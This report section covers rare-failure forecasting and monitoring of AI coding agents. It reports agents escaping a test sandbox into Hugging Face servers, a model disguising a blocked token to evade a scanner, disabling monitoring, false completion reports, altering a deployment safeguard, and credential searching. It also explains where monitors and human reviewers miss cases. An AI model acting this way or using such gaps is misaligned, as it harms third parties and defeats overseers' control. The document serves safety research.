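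The second set of experiments tested for power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration, in which a model moves its own weights or other important information outside its developer's control. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions under 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model to set it up for its own use. In an example from Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, the model can analyse an organisation's existing policies or create new ones, and choosing to create new ones counts as power-seeking. The elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks the misaligned option.

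Jones and colleagues compared their line with a simpler log-normal method. That method fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts determine its forecast for extreme ones. The table shows their average errors converted to factors, where 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
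| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

For misuse, 72% of the straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the average error was a factor of 47, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, the share within a factor of ten was 86%.

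Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight-line method underestimated the worst query's risk in 34% of misuse forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. For misaligned actions, the straight-line method underestimated risk 24% of the time, while the log-normal method did so about 90% of the time in tests with 100 or 200 system prompts. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the straight-line method tends to overestimate risk.

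The low error factor of 1.1 for misaligned actions partly reflects easy forecasts, where some system prompt in the test already made the model choose the misaligned answer. When no system prompt in the test had raised the probability of that answer above 50%, the error factor was 1.5 for the line and 1.9 for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues don't report what share of forecasts in these experiments fell within a factor of ten. They also warn that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

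The main misuse results have a similar weakness. To save computation, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would answer with one particular sentence, although a model can convey the same information in many other ways. In a smaller trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each query and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst query in the test was the worst there would be. These forecasts extended to only 10,000 queries.

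None of the experiments measured deception. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extending the line by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at such scales but could not check this, because doing so would mean running a billion prompts.

### Sampling from a less safe version

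Fitting the line requires an accurate elicitation probability for each test prompt, and measuring these by repeated sampling can take many answers. If a prompt produces a failure once in 10,000 answers, a tester needs about 100,000 answers to see ten failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to choose which prompts to sample more heavily when the budget is fixed. Another approach is to make failures more common and then correct the estimated rate for that change.

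Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this with importance sampling, the reweighting method that can also find the deceptions a monitor missed. They first made a less safe version of the model by altering its internal activity, for example by partly removing the pattern associated with refusing a request. They sampled answers from that version, had another model judge which were harmful, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

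weight = probability of the answer from the original model ÷ its probability from the less safe version

The sum of the weights divided by the number of samples estimates the original model's elicitation probability. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer 0.01% of the time and the less safe version gives it 20% of the time. About 100 of 500 samples from the less safe version will be that answer, each with a weight of 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct 0.01%. If the 500 samples came from the original instead, there would be a 95% chance that none of them contained that answer.

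Angell and colleagues tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling matched the probabilities estimated from these 10,000 answers per request with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also needed fewer samples for two behaviours closer to deception: telling users what they want to hear and making up facts. The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use it on a closed model such as GPT-5.4 without the developer's help.

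Logit path extrapolation, a second method from 2026, also starts from a less safe version of the model, but blends its logits with the original's instead of reweighting its answers. Logits are the scores a model gives to each possible next word or word fragment before turning them into probabilities. The method measures the failure rate at several blends where failures are common, then extends the trend to the unblended original. If the rate is 10% when the original makes up 50% of the blend, 1% at 60% and 0.1% at 70%, a straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts a rate of 1 in a million for the original.

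On the small model Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than direct sampling and did better than importance sampling. However, the task was only to separate harmful requests that the model would fulfil at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would never fulfil, which is narrower than estimating a rate. A method can rank prompts well and still be wrong about their probabilities. The straight-line trend between blends has also been observed but not proved.

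### When the less safe version fails differently

Both methods can go wrong if the two versions of the model fail in different ways. For example, a coding model might hide a failed test in 1 report out of 100,000 and invent a test result in 1 out of a million, while its less safe version invents results in a fifth of its reports but hides failures no more often than the original. Extrapolating from the blends would track the rate of invented results and predict a total failure rate of about 1 in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

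Importance sampling would be right on average here, but its estimate would be too low in most runs. In 99% of runs with 1,000 samples, no hidden failure would appear and the estimate would be about 1 in a million. In the remaining 1%, a single hidden failure would appear with a weight of 1, and the estimate would jump to about 1 in 1,000, roughly 90 times too high. A developer who ran it only once would probably get the low figure and see no sign that it had missed the hidden failures.

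In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use only the original model, without the less safe version. Their method starts many answers and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies the unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in failure and drops some of the others, adjusting the answers' weights so that the total probability stays the same. On three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, its average estimates were 14% to 26% away from the reference rates, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method with the same number of samples.

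Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when researchers widen the definition of failure after collecting their samples. As with the coding model, samples aimed at one kind of failure contain too few of another. On a small story-writing model, they lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic. For the widest definition, reused samples from Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, while most versions of the new method stayed within about 2%. However, the new method's efficiency gain is smaller. For a behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

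Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a third method. They repeatedly replace the end of an answer with a new one, favour more extreme replacements, and then correct for that preference. So far they have shown the method only on a small story-writing model, where the rare event was text too difficult for children.

All of these methods have to produce some failures, which may be impossible if nobody can find a prompt that triggers one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has studied an alternative that uses only the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. This method fits a distribution to that activity and calculates how often the distribution would produce the unwanted output. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares the method with importance sampling on very small models,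 for outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling was more accurate overall.

That ranking can depend on how one scores the errors. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that importance sampling over prompts often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs and returns an estimate of zero. They also compared two methods based on internal activity, and their own usually did better when underestimates and overestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, ARC's older method could do better because it tends to estimate too high. A developer deciding whether a model might cause a catastrophe could reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

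### Whether the test prompts resemble real ones

Even with accurate elicitation probabilities, a forecast for deployment assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the deployment prompts. Jones and colleagues met this assumption by drawing both sets from the same 100,000 queries. Angell and colleagues took a similar approach to forecasting the worst risk on unseen prompts. They had Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each and split the results at random, so both sets contained versions of many of the same requests. Their forecasts were accurate, but the set of unseen prompts was only a little over twice as large as the test set.

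Wording had a far larger effect here than in Apollo's tests of GPT-5. One question about spreading xenophobia had an elicitation probability of about 1 in a million on Microsoft's Phi-4 model. For the most harmful rewording, which had nearly the same meaning, the probability was 19%. A developer who tests only one phrasing of each request could therefore miss most of the risk from people who phrase it differently.

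Even a random sample of real prompts can be too small to include the dangerous kinds. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the straight-line method to WildChat prompts that the dataset marks as toxic. For eleven open-weight models with between 270 million and 32 billion weights, the paper used 44 prompts to forecast the highest probability, among larger samples of prompts, that a model would start its reply with an offensive word. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast.

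Forty-four prompts is less than half the size of the smallest test that Jones and colleagues used, and the result may not generalise to tests with thousands of prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum found that, on a similar measure from WildChat, forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. The deployment set was always ten times as large as the test. A larger test can therefore turn an underestimate into an overestimate, so no fixed safety margin would correct the error.

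The researchers attribute the underestimates partly to rare kinds of prompt. In one artificial experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has about a 13% chance of including one, while a deployment of 891 has about a 94% chance. If the test includes none, the line fitted to its results describes only the ordinary prompts. When they also drew the test from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

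Missing a rare kind of prompt can make a forecast of the worst case much too low while hardly affecting the expected count. In the earlier example, the line predicted an elicitation probability of 0.13 for the worst prompt in 100,000. Suppose the same problem arises there, because 1 real prompt in 100,000 is of a kind that the line doesn't describe and has an elicitation probability of 0.5. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including one. The forecast of worst-query risk would then be almost four times too low, but the average failure rate would rise only from 5 to 5.5 per 100,000.

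Schwarzer and Niekum propose keeping the forecasting method and training the model until its worst failures lie close to the line. In the artificial experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made the failures much less likely. On WildChat, their first attempts left the models unable to give usable replies. A gentler version preserved normal answers and cut the squared error by a factor of about three, in a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

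Developers can avoid part of the problem by measuring elicitation probabilities on recent conversations, like those in OpenAI's replays, instead of invented prompts, which they would have to reweight to match traffic. But these conversations can't represent attackers who change their prompts after seeing what the new model refuses. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecast after release, using the highest elicitation probabilities in live traffic to estimate how much longer the model can run before a failure becomes likely.

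## Human review of flagged coding agents: GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

After deploying a model, its developer can look for failures directly by having a monitor flag suspicious tasks for people to review. OpenAI does this with the coding agents its own employees use. Its monitor grades each task from 0 to 4 for the severity of any misbehaviour, and people mainly review levels 3 and 4. In the GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026, OpenAI reported that 0.01% of replayed tasks reached level 3 and none reached level 4.

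The number of severe cases that reviewers catch depends on the monitor's recall at level 3, how many flags the reviewers have time to read, and how well they judge those flags. The card gives several figures for the monitor's recall but none for the reviewers' recall.

### What the levels mean

The 0.01% comes from replaying employees' coding tasks with simulated tools. The monitor assigned each replay a category of misbehaviour and a level. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had the same rate at level 3.

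The later system card for GPT-6 Astra defines the levels more fully. Level 3 is misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 is behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says most misbehaviour is less severe, such as overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success.

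The most common kind of deception, falsely reporting that a job is finished, would usually be rated 1 or 2, so reviewers who concentrate on levels 3 and 4 will see little of it. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, and nearly all of that was at low severity. It more often acted as though existing work was its own, ignored limits on what code it could change, or started making changes when the user had only asked a question.

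### Recall measured on 21 transcripts

The monitor caught almost all the sabotage in two sets of examples that researchers had constructed, with recall of 100% on one and 99.1% on the other. It caught less of the real misbehaviour. On 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as level 3, its recall at that level was 97.6%, and on 63 that OpenAI had labelled as borderline, it was 69%.

OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of the 21 transcripts, so the 97.6% means it was right in about 205 of 210 runs. Getting 20 of the 21 transcripts right would be 95.2%. The five errors could all come from one transcript that the monitor got wrong half the time, or from five transcripts that it got wrong once each. As with repeated runs of a single test scenario, rerunning the monitor on the same transcripts gives little information about how it would do on others.

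Even a perfect score on 21 transcripts would leave a lot of room for a lower recall. If the true recall is r and the transcripts are independent, the monitor catches all of them with probability r^21. The lowest recall that would give a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

r = 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.87

This is the rule of three applied to misses, since 3 ÷ 21 is about 14%. If the monitor had missed one transcript completely, the limit would drop to 79%. To show that recall is at least 97%, OpenAI would need about 100 severe transcripts and no misses. That would take about a million tasks if one in 10,000 were severe. The measured recall will also be too high if OpenAI found some of the 21 with an earlier version of the monitor, because that would favour easy cases.

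The monitor's recall depends on whether the developer counts borderline cases as severe. If the developer counted them all, and real traffic had the same mix as the labelled transcripts, with three borderline cases for every clear one, recall would be 76% rather than 98%.

OpenAI also tested how the monitor would handle kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions don't cover. For each category in turn, the researchers removed most or all of the description and reran the monitor on real cases from that category. The monitor still graded 95% of the severe cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. More than half of the severe cases of a new kind would therefore fall below the levels that people mainly read. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI had already thought of every category it removed.

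### How many hours the flags take

The work of reviewing flags follows from the same quantities as precision:

review time = N × [p × r + (1 − p) × f] × t

N is the number of tasks, p the share that are severe, r the monitor's recall, f its false-positive rate and t the time a person spends on each flag. The part in square brackets is the share of tasks the monitor flags.

If the monitor flags 0.01% of 10 million tasks, people have 1,000 flags to read. At ten minutes each, that takes 167 hours, or about a month for one person. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would add about 10,000 flags and 1,670 hours, or a month's work for ten more people. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add much less work, about 100 flags and 17 hours if 1,000 of the tasks are severe.

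On the tasks in the GPT-5.5 study, the monitor's false-positive rate at level 3 must have been far below 0.1%, because true and false flags together made up only 0.01% of tasks. Most of those flags could still have been false, so this doesn't establish the monitor's precision. The share of tasks flagged can also change when the developer changes the monitor. By September 2026 OpenAI was tracking 11 categories of misbehaviour instead of 6, and the monitor put 0.135% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks at level 3 or above. That figure can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 0.01%, because both the model and the monitor had changed. At the new rate, reviewing the flagged tasks out of 10 million would take about 2,250 hours.

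Ten minutes may also be too short to review an agent that works for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked its access token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a reviewer would have to follow the whole sequence to see what the model was doing. If each review took an hour, the 1,000 flags would take 1,000 hours.

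### Lowering the threshold

OpenAI could catch more of the new kinds of misbehaviour by having people also read the flags at level 2. The table shows how much extra reading this might take over 10 million tasks that include 100 severe cases of a new kind. It assumes that the monitor puts 45 of these cases at level 3 and 50 at level 2, which fits OpenAI's test. The total number of level 2 flags, 1% of all tasks, is invented.

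| Levels that people read | Flags | Hours of review | New severe cases flagged | New severe cases missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 and 4 | 1,000 | 167 | 45 | 55 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 100,000 | 16,700 | 95 | 5 |

The lower threshold flags 50 additional severe cases, each requiring about 330 more hours of review. That might be worthwhile if a single case could destroy a company's data, but few companies could hire enough people to do it for all their traffic. Reviewing level 1 flags as well would be infeasible. The monitor put 13.62% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks at level 1 or 2, so 10 million tasks would produce about 1.4 million such flags, enough work for more than 100 people for a year.

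Reviewers could instead read a random sample of the lower levels, which would take less time. Reading 5% of the level 2 flags in the example would take about 825 hours and have a 92% chance of including at least one of the 50 new cases. One case may be enough, because the developer can then describe the new kind of misbehaviour in the monitor's instructions and rerun the monitor on the old tasks. OpenAI says it is developing further monitoring stages that move tasks up from levels 1 and 2 when they look novel or unusual. If those stages work, reviewers would find the new cases with less reading than with a random sample.

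### How well people judge what they read

The table counts a severe case as dealt with once the monitor has flagged it. But somebody also has to read the flag and recognise the problem:

share of severe cases caught = monitor's recall × share of flags read × reviewers' recall

If the monitor flags 97.6% of severe cases, the reviewers have time to read only half of the flagged cases, and they recognise 70% of the severe cases they read, then they catch only 34% of all severe cases.

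A reviewer's recall probably depends on how many false alarms come with the real ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the base-rate problem to systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. In its example, 1 log record in 50,000 is part of an attack. Even a system that detects every attack would then need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

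Axelsson believed that if precision were low, the security officer would learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate every one. As support, the paper cites burglars' wisdom that the best time to get past an alarm system is during the day, when guards are used to false alarms. Axelsson left it to later research to find out what precision an officer would tolerate.

Hospitals call this problem alarm fatigue. So many bedside alarms need no action that staff may respond slowly to one that does. Even when people are actively searching images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, experiments show that they miss a larger share of the targets when few images contain one. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything give up on each image sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

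The base rate of severe cases among the flags reviewers read is the monitor's precision. In the example with 1,000 severe cases and 10,000 false alarms, about 9% of the flags are severe. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, half would be. A monitor with many false alarms therefore adds to reviewers' hours and probably lowers their recall as well. OpenAI's level 4, the most serious flag the system can raise, is an extreme case. By September 2026, every level 4 flag outside artificial tests had been a false alarm, so a reviewer would have some reason to expect the next one to be false too.

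*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) applies the idea to people who approve or reject a coding agent's riskier actions. Each request uses up some of their attention and makes them more likely to approve the next one without thinking. The agent is therefore safest when the system refers only some of the actions to a person.

OpenAI's recall figures show how much fatigue would cancel the benefit of reading level 2. Lowering the threshold helps only if the gain in the monitor's recall is larger than the loss in the reviewers'. They must keep at least this share of their accuracy:

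monitor's recall at level 3 ÷ monitor's recall at level 2

| Kind of severe case | Monitor's recall at level 3 | Monitor's recall at level 2 | Accuracy reviewers must keep |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear | 97.6% | up to 100% | 98% |
| Borderline | 69% | 98.2% | 70% |
| New kind | under 50% | 95% | under 53% |

For clear cases, the lower threshold does harm if it makes reviewers even 3% less accurate. For new kinds of misbehaviour, reviewers could lose almost half their accuracy and still catch more cases than before. This is a good reason to separate the two jobs, with one group reading level 3 and another sampling the lower levels for anything unfamiliar.

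### Evidence from people who check agents

Studies suggest that people checking AI agents have recall well below 100% even without fatigue. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their checks but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic tests instead of looking for evidence about the particular change.

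Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operated a computer to answer questions. With the usual display, a long list of steps and summaries, people missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Such an interface reduces t in the formula for review time but does not improve reviewers' recall, and the extra confidence could make their mistakes harder to notice.

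Declining attention is also hard to see from outside. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for a condition in which reviewers come to trust the automated output, approve requests by reflex, and over time may lose the skills to judge the work. This can continue for a long time before a failure reveals it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent, since a falling rate may indicate fatigue. It also recommends moving people between tasks and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI.

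However, a falling rate of disagreement could also mean that the agent has improved. A developer could measure the reviewers' recall directly by slipping known severe transcripts into their queue. If they recognised 40 out of 50, their estimated recall would be 80%, with a plausible range from 66% to 90%. The extra cases would also make severe transcripts more common in the queue, which might itself help reviewers notice them.

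### The alert of June 27

In the summer of 2026, a mistaken review at OpenAI had serious consequences. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test that required them to find and exploit software flaws. They broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on 41 production servers.

A security tool raised an alert on June 27, weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On-call staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the test did not need to stop. Another team had seen an agent use the message board a month earlier. OpenAI later wrote that some early signals could, in hindsight, have prompted a faster response.

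OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how an alert on July 19 did lead the company to shut the test down, but Hugging Face had disclosed the breach three days earlier. June 27 would count as a success in a calculation of the tool's recall, because the tool flagged real misbehaviour and people looked into it. The error was in the last factor, the reviewers' judgement. These accounts don't indicate that the staff were tired or overloaded. They may simply have underestimated what the agents could do next.

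OpenAI has since changed what happens when nobody acts on a flag. The news site CyberScoop reports that staff will now get an alert within 30 minutes of a detected problem, and that work will pause automatically if they leave the problem unresolved. The change does not help when someone reads the flag and wrongly dismisses it, as happened in June.

### Letting users judge the alert

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring far beyond employees' coding tasks. Inside the company, the monitoring covers all use of the model with tools, including in tests and training runs, and can page people who are able to stop the work. For customers, it covers tool use in ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's main interface for developers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this takes "significant compute cost", which is in addition to any human time.

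OpenAI leaves part of the review to users. When the monitor detects a potentially severe problem, it can pause the conversation. In some products, the user can then read an explanation, look at what the agent did, and decide whether to let it continue. The monitor stays on if they do. OpenAI had tried something similar with its long-running internal model, letting employees resume a session if they judged the alert to be false. The first version was deliberately cautious, and the company later adjusted it to interrupt people less often.

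This leaves each person with very little to review. If the monitor paused 0.063% of tasks, the share of Astra's replayed tasks that reached level 3, then 10 million tasks would produce about 6,300 pauses, which would take about 1,050 hours to review. But someone who gives the agent ten tasks a day would see a pause only about once in five months. Customers' work differs from that of OpenAI's employees, so the real rate could be quite different, but few people would see enough alerts to grow tired of them.

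Users also know things that an outside reviewer has to guess. In one case, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed code branch, and Astra altered a safeguard that allowed deployment only from the main branch. The monitor rated this level 3. The user would know whether they meant the request to include overriding the safeguard.

But a user who wants the job done has a reason to press "continue", and may not understand the risk. The harm may also fall on someone other than the user, as it did on Hugging Face. Because OpenAI has promised not to keep some customers' data, a detailed explanation isn't always available. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor pauses the agent. For some developers' requests, the system can send an alert but can't connect the requests into one task or pause them.

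### Half as many severe flags for Astra

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's tasks at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. The share of tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 fell less, from 19.46% for Sol to 13.62% for Astra. Astra was flagged less often than Sol for behaviors including deception and concealed uncertainty, but more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

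There were so few severe flags that the true fall could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%, assuming the flags are independent. False alarms probably hide some of the improvement, as in the comparison of o3 with GPT-5. If 20 of the flags on each model were false, the true cases would have fallen by 74%. But the monitor may catch a smaller share of severe cases if a model hides its reasoning. If it caught Astra's less than half as often as Sol's, there might be no improvement.

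Neither model received a level 4 flag. With zero flags in 54,218 tasks, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 550 such flags per 10 million tasks.

Astra's reasoning more often mentioned being evaluated than Sol's did, and this awareness could have made Astra behave better during the replay. OpenAI checked this by keeping only the tasks where neither model mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning. Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the difference, though the check can't rule out awareness that the models didn't state.

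A broader objection is that flags on ordinary tasks are weak evidence of whether a model is aligned. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to agents being too eager to finish the job and assuming they may do anything not clearly forbidden. Training can make an agent more careful about both without changing what it would do if the stakes were higher or it expected nobody to notice.

Because the tasks came from real work, the comparison is still good evidence that employees who give Astra similar tasks will see fewer severe oversteps than they did with Sol, and that reviewers will have about half as many severe flags to read. OpenAI describes the result as an extra signal about risk inside the company, not a direct measure of safety for customers. Its broader claim that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol needs evidence from situations where the model had more to gain by misbehaving.

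## Breast cancer screening

OpenAI used 21 real transcripts to measure how well its monitor catches severe misbehaviour. The Dutch breast cancer screening programme can measure its performance on nearly 10,000 cancers a year, because it follows women after a negative result and counts those who later turn out to have cancer. Medical researchers have also spent decades studying whether finding more cases reduces harm, a question that matters just as much for AI monitors.

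### From mammogram to diagnosis

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts. If the radiologists who read it see a possible sign of cancer, the programme calls the woman back for further scans. If doubt remains, a doctor takes a biopsy, a small sample of tissue for a laboratory to examine. The table follows 1,000 women through one round of screening. The Dutch figures come from RIVM's *Monitor Dutch breast cancer screening programme 2024* (2025). The Welsh figures come from Public Health Wales' *Breast Test Wales Annual Statistical Report 2023-24* (2026), which doesn't count missed cancers.

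| Per 1,000 women screened | Netherlands, 2024 | Wales, 2023–24 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Called back | 23 | 36 |
| Biopsied | about 12 | 18 |
| Diagnosed with cancer | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Diagnosed later, after a clear result | 2.7 | – |
| Precision of a call-back | 32% | 27% |
| Precision of a decision to biopsy | about 60% | about 55% |

The Dutch biopsy figure is an estimate from RIVM's data on false alarms. Biopsy precision for both countries assumes that biopsies confirmed every cancer. The figure of 2.7 later diagnoses is for screening in 2021, because such cancers take time to appear.

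About 1% of the women who arrive for screening have cancer. The share is about 30% among those called back and more than half among those biopsied. Each stage raises the base rate for the next, so doctors need to perform a biopsy, the most invasive test, on fewer than 20 women in 1,000. A developer who sends a monitor's flags to a second, more careful monitor relies on the same effect.

Radiologists are less accurate than the invented monitor that flagged 90% of deceptive turns and 1% of innocent ones. The National Evaluation Team for Breast Cancer Screening's *National evaluation of breast cancer screening in the Netherlands* (2023) gives a sensitivity (recall) of 76% and a false-positive rate of 1.7% for Dutch screening between 2013 and 2017. Even so, 29% of the women called back had cancer, compared with a precision of 0.09% for the monitor, because about 1 in 110 women screened had the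 disease. If only 1 in 100,000 had it, then by Bayes' rule, with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, about 1 in 2,300 women called back would have cancer.

The false-positive rate also depends on whether radiologists have an earlier mammogram for comparison. The Dutch rate was 5.3% at first screenings, when they have none, and 1.3% at later screenings. Sensitivity was almost the same, at 77% and 75%. A monitor might similarly raise more false alarms about a new customer's coding agent than about one whose normal work it has on record, so a developer should measure the false-positive rate separately for each.

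### False alarms over ten years

Most women attend screening many times, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each visit. In *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) studied about 3 million mammograms from 900,000 American women. They estimated that 50% to 56% of women screened every year would have at least one false alarm in ten years, depending on the type of X-ray, compared with 36% to 38% of women screened every two years.

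The formula for independent events gives a close match to these results. On standard digital mammograms taken about two years apart, 9.5% of examinations led to a false alarm. If examinations were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five would be 1 − 0.905^5, or 39%. The estimate from the data was 38%.

The same formula gives about 6% for five later screenings in the Netherlands, where radiologists call back far fewer women. The National Evaluation Team directly estimated the Dutch risk at 9.1% after seven screenings and 13.5% after eleven.

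False alarms also make women less likely to return for screening. In the Netherlands, 91% to 93% of women with a correct clear result attend their next screening, compared with 72% to 81% of women who have had a false alarm. Women who return after a false alarm are about 1.6 times as likely to be diagnosed with breast cancer later. False alarms therefore discourage some of the women who have most to gain from screening, although some of them have check-ups at a hospital instead. Similarly, an AI monitor that keeps interrupting honest work could lead the customers with the riskiest tasks to switch to a product without a monitor.

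### Counting what screening misses

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. Programmes use interval cancers to estimate how many cancers they missed. In the Dutch data for 2013–2017, screening found 35,001 cancers and another 11,053 were interval cancers, so sensitivity was 35,001 ÷ 46,054, or 76%.

Some interval cancers grew so fast that they were not yet visible when the mammogram was taken. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They found visible signs of cancer in 31% and nothing abnormal in the other 69%. If the Dutch cases divided in the same way, radiologists detected 91% of visible cancers and overlooked about 3,400.

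The 76% is closer to the chance that screening will find a woman's cancer in time, which is what she wants to know. The 91% better measures how well radiologists read the images, but it is probably too high. Interval cancers don't include slow-growing tumours that radiologists overlook in one round and find in the next, and the programme counts those as successes.

For AI, later complaints from users could serve part of the same purpose. If a coding agent says that its tests passed when it never ran them, the user may find out when the software breaks. The developer could then check whether the monitor had flagged the original conversation. But unlike most cancers, many deceptions are never discovered. For example, a user who gets a correct answer from a model that only pretended to search the web has no reason to complain.

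A developer could estimate how many deceptions go unreported from how often users complain about those the monitor flags. Suppose it flagged 900 deceptions without alerting the users, and 90 of those users complained. If users are equally likely to complain about deceptions the monitor missed, then 100 complaints about unflagged conversations imply 1,000 misses. The monitor's recall would be 47%, whereas counting only the complaints as misses would give 90%. Even 47% may be too high, because deceptions that escape a monitor are probably harder for users to notice too.

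Random audits can find deceptions that nobody reports. For example, an auditor could rerun the tests that a sample of coding agents claimed to have passed. This check doesn't depend on the model's reasoning or on a user's suspicions. Serious incidents are too rare to give a rate, but developers can trace each one to earlier warnings, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. English screening services do this routinely. According to *Your guide to NHS breast screening*, they review a woman's earlier results if she is diagnosed between appointments, and she can ask to see the findings. This is possible because they keep mammograms for at least eight years. A developer that deletes conversations after a month could not investigate later complaints about them.

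### Why clear cases make a test look better

A test usually performs better on clear, known cases than on the mix of cases seen in practice, which medical researchers call the spectrum effect. For example, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that an AI system reading Norwegian mammograms gave its highest suspicion score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, but to only 44.5% of those that became interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. In a programme like the Dutch one, where 24% of cancers are interval cancers, the system would give that score to about 82% of all cancers.

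The older version of the system gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. The newer version gave it to more of them but did no better on interval cancers. A developer who tested only on screen-detected cancers would have concluded that the system had improved on both kinds.

Developers can make the same mistake with AI monitors. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents caught 99% to 100% of constructed sabotage but only 69% of real borderline cases. Suppose a developer plants obvious lies in a test and its monitor catches 95% of them, but only 40% of lies in real traffic are this obvious, and the monitor catches half of the rest. Its recall in real traffic is then 68%. If there are 1,000 lies, the monitor catches 680 and misses 320. The developer, assuming 95% recall, estimates that it missed 36, so any estimate of harm based on the misses would be about nine times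 too low.

Adding more planted lies of the same kind would make the 95% figure more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 68%. The developer would need lies that came to light in other ways, such as through complaints and random audits, and separate recall figures for obvious and subtle lies. If the honest conversations in the test set are simple, the false-positive rate will look too low.

### When more detection does not mean less harm

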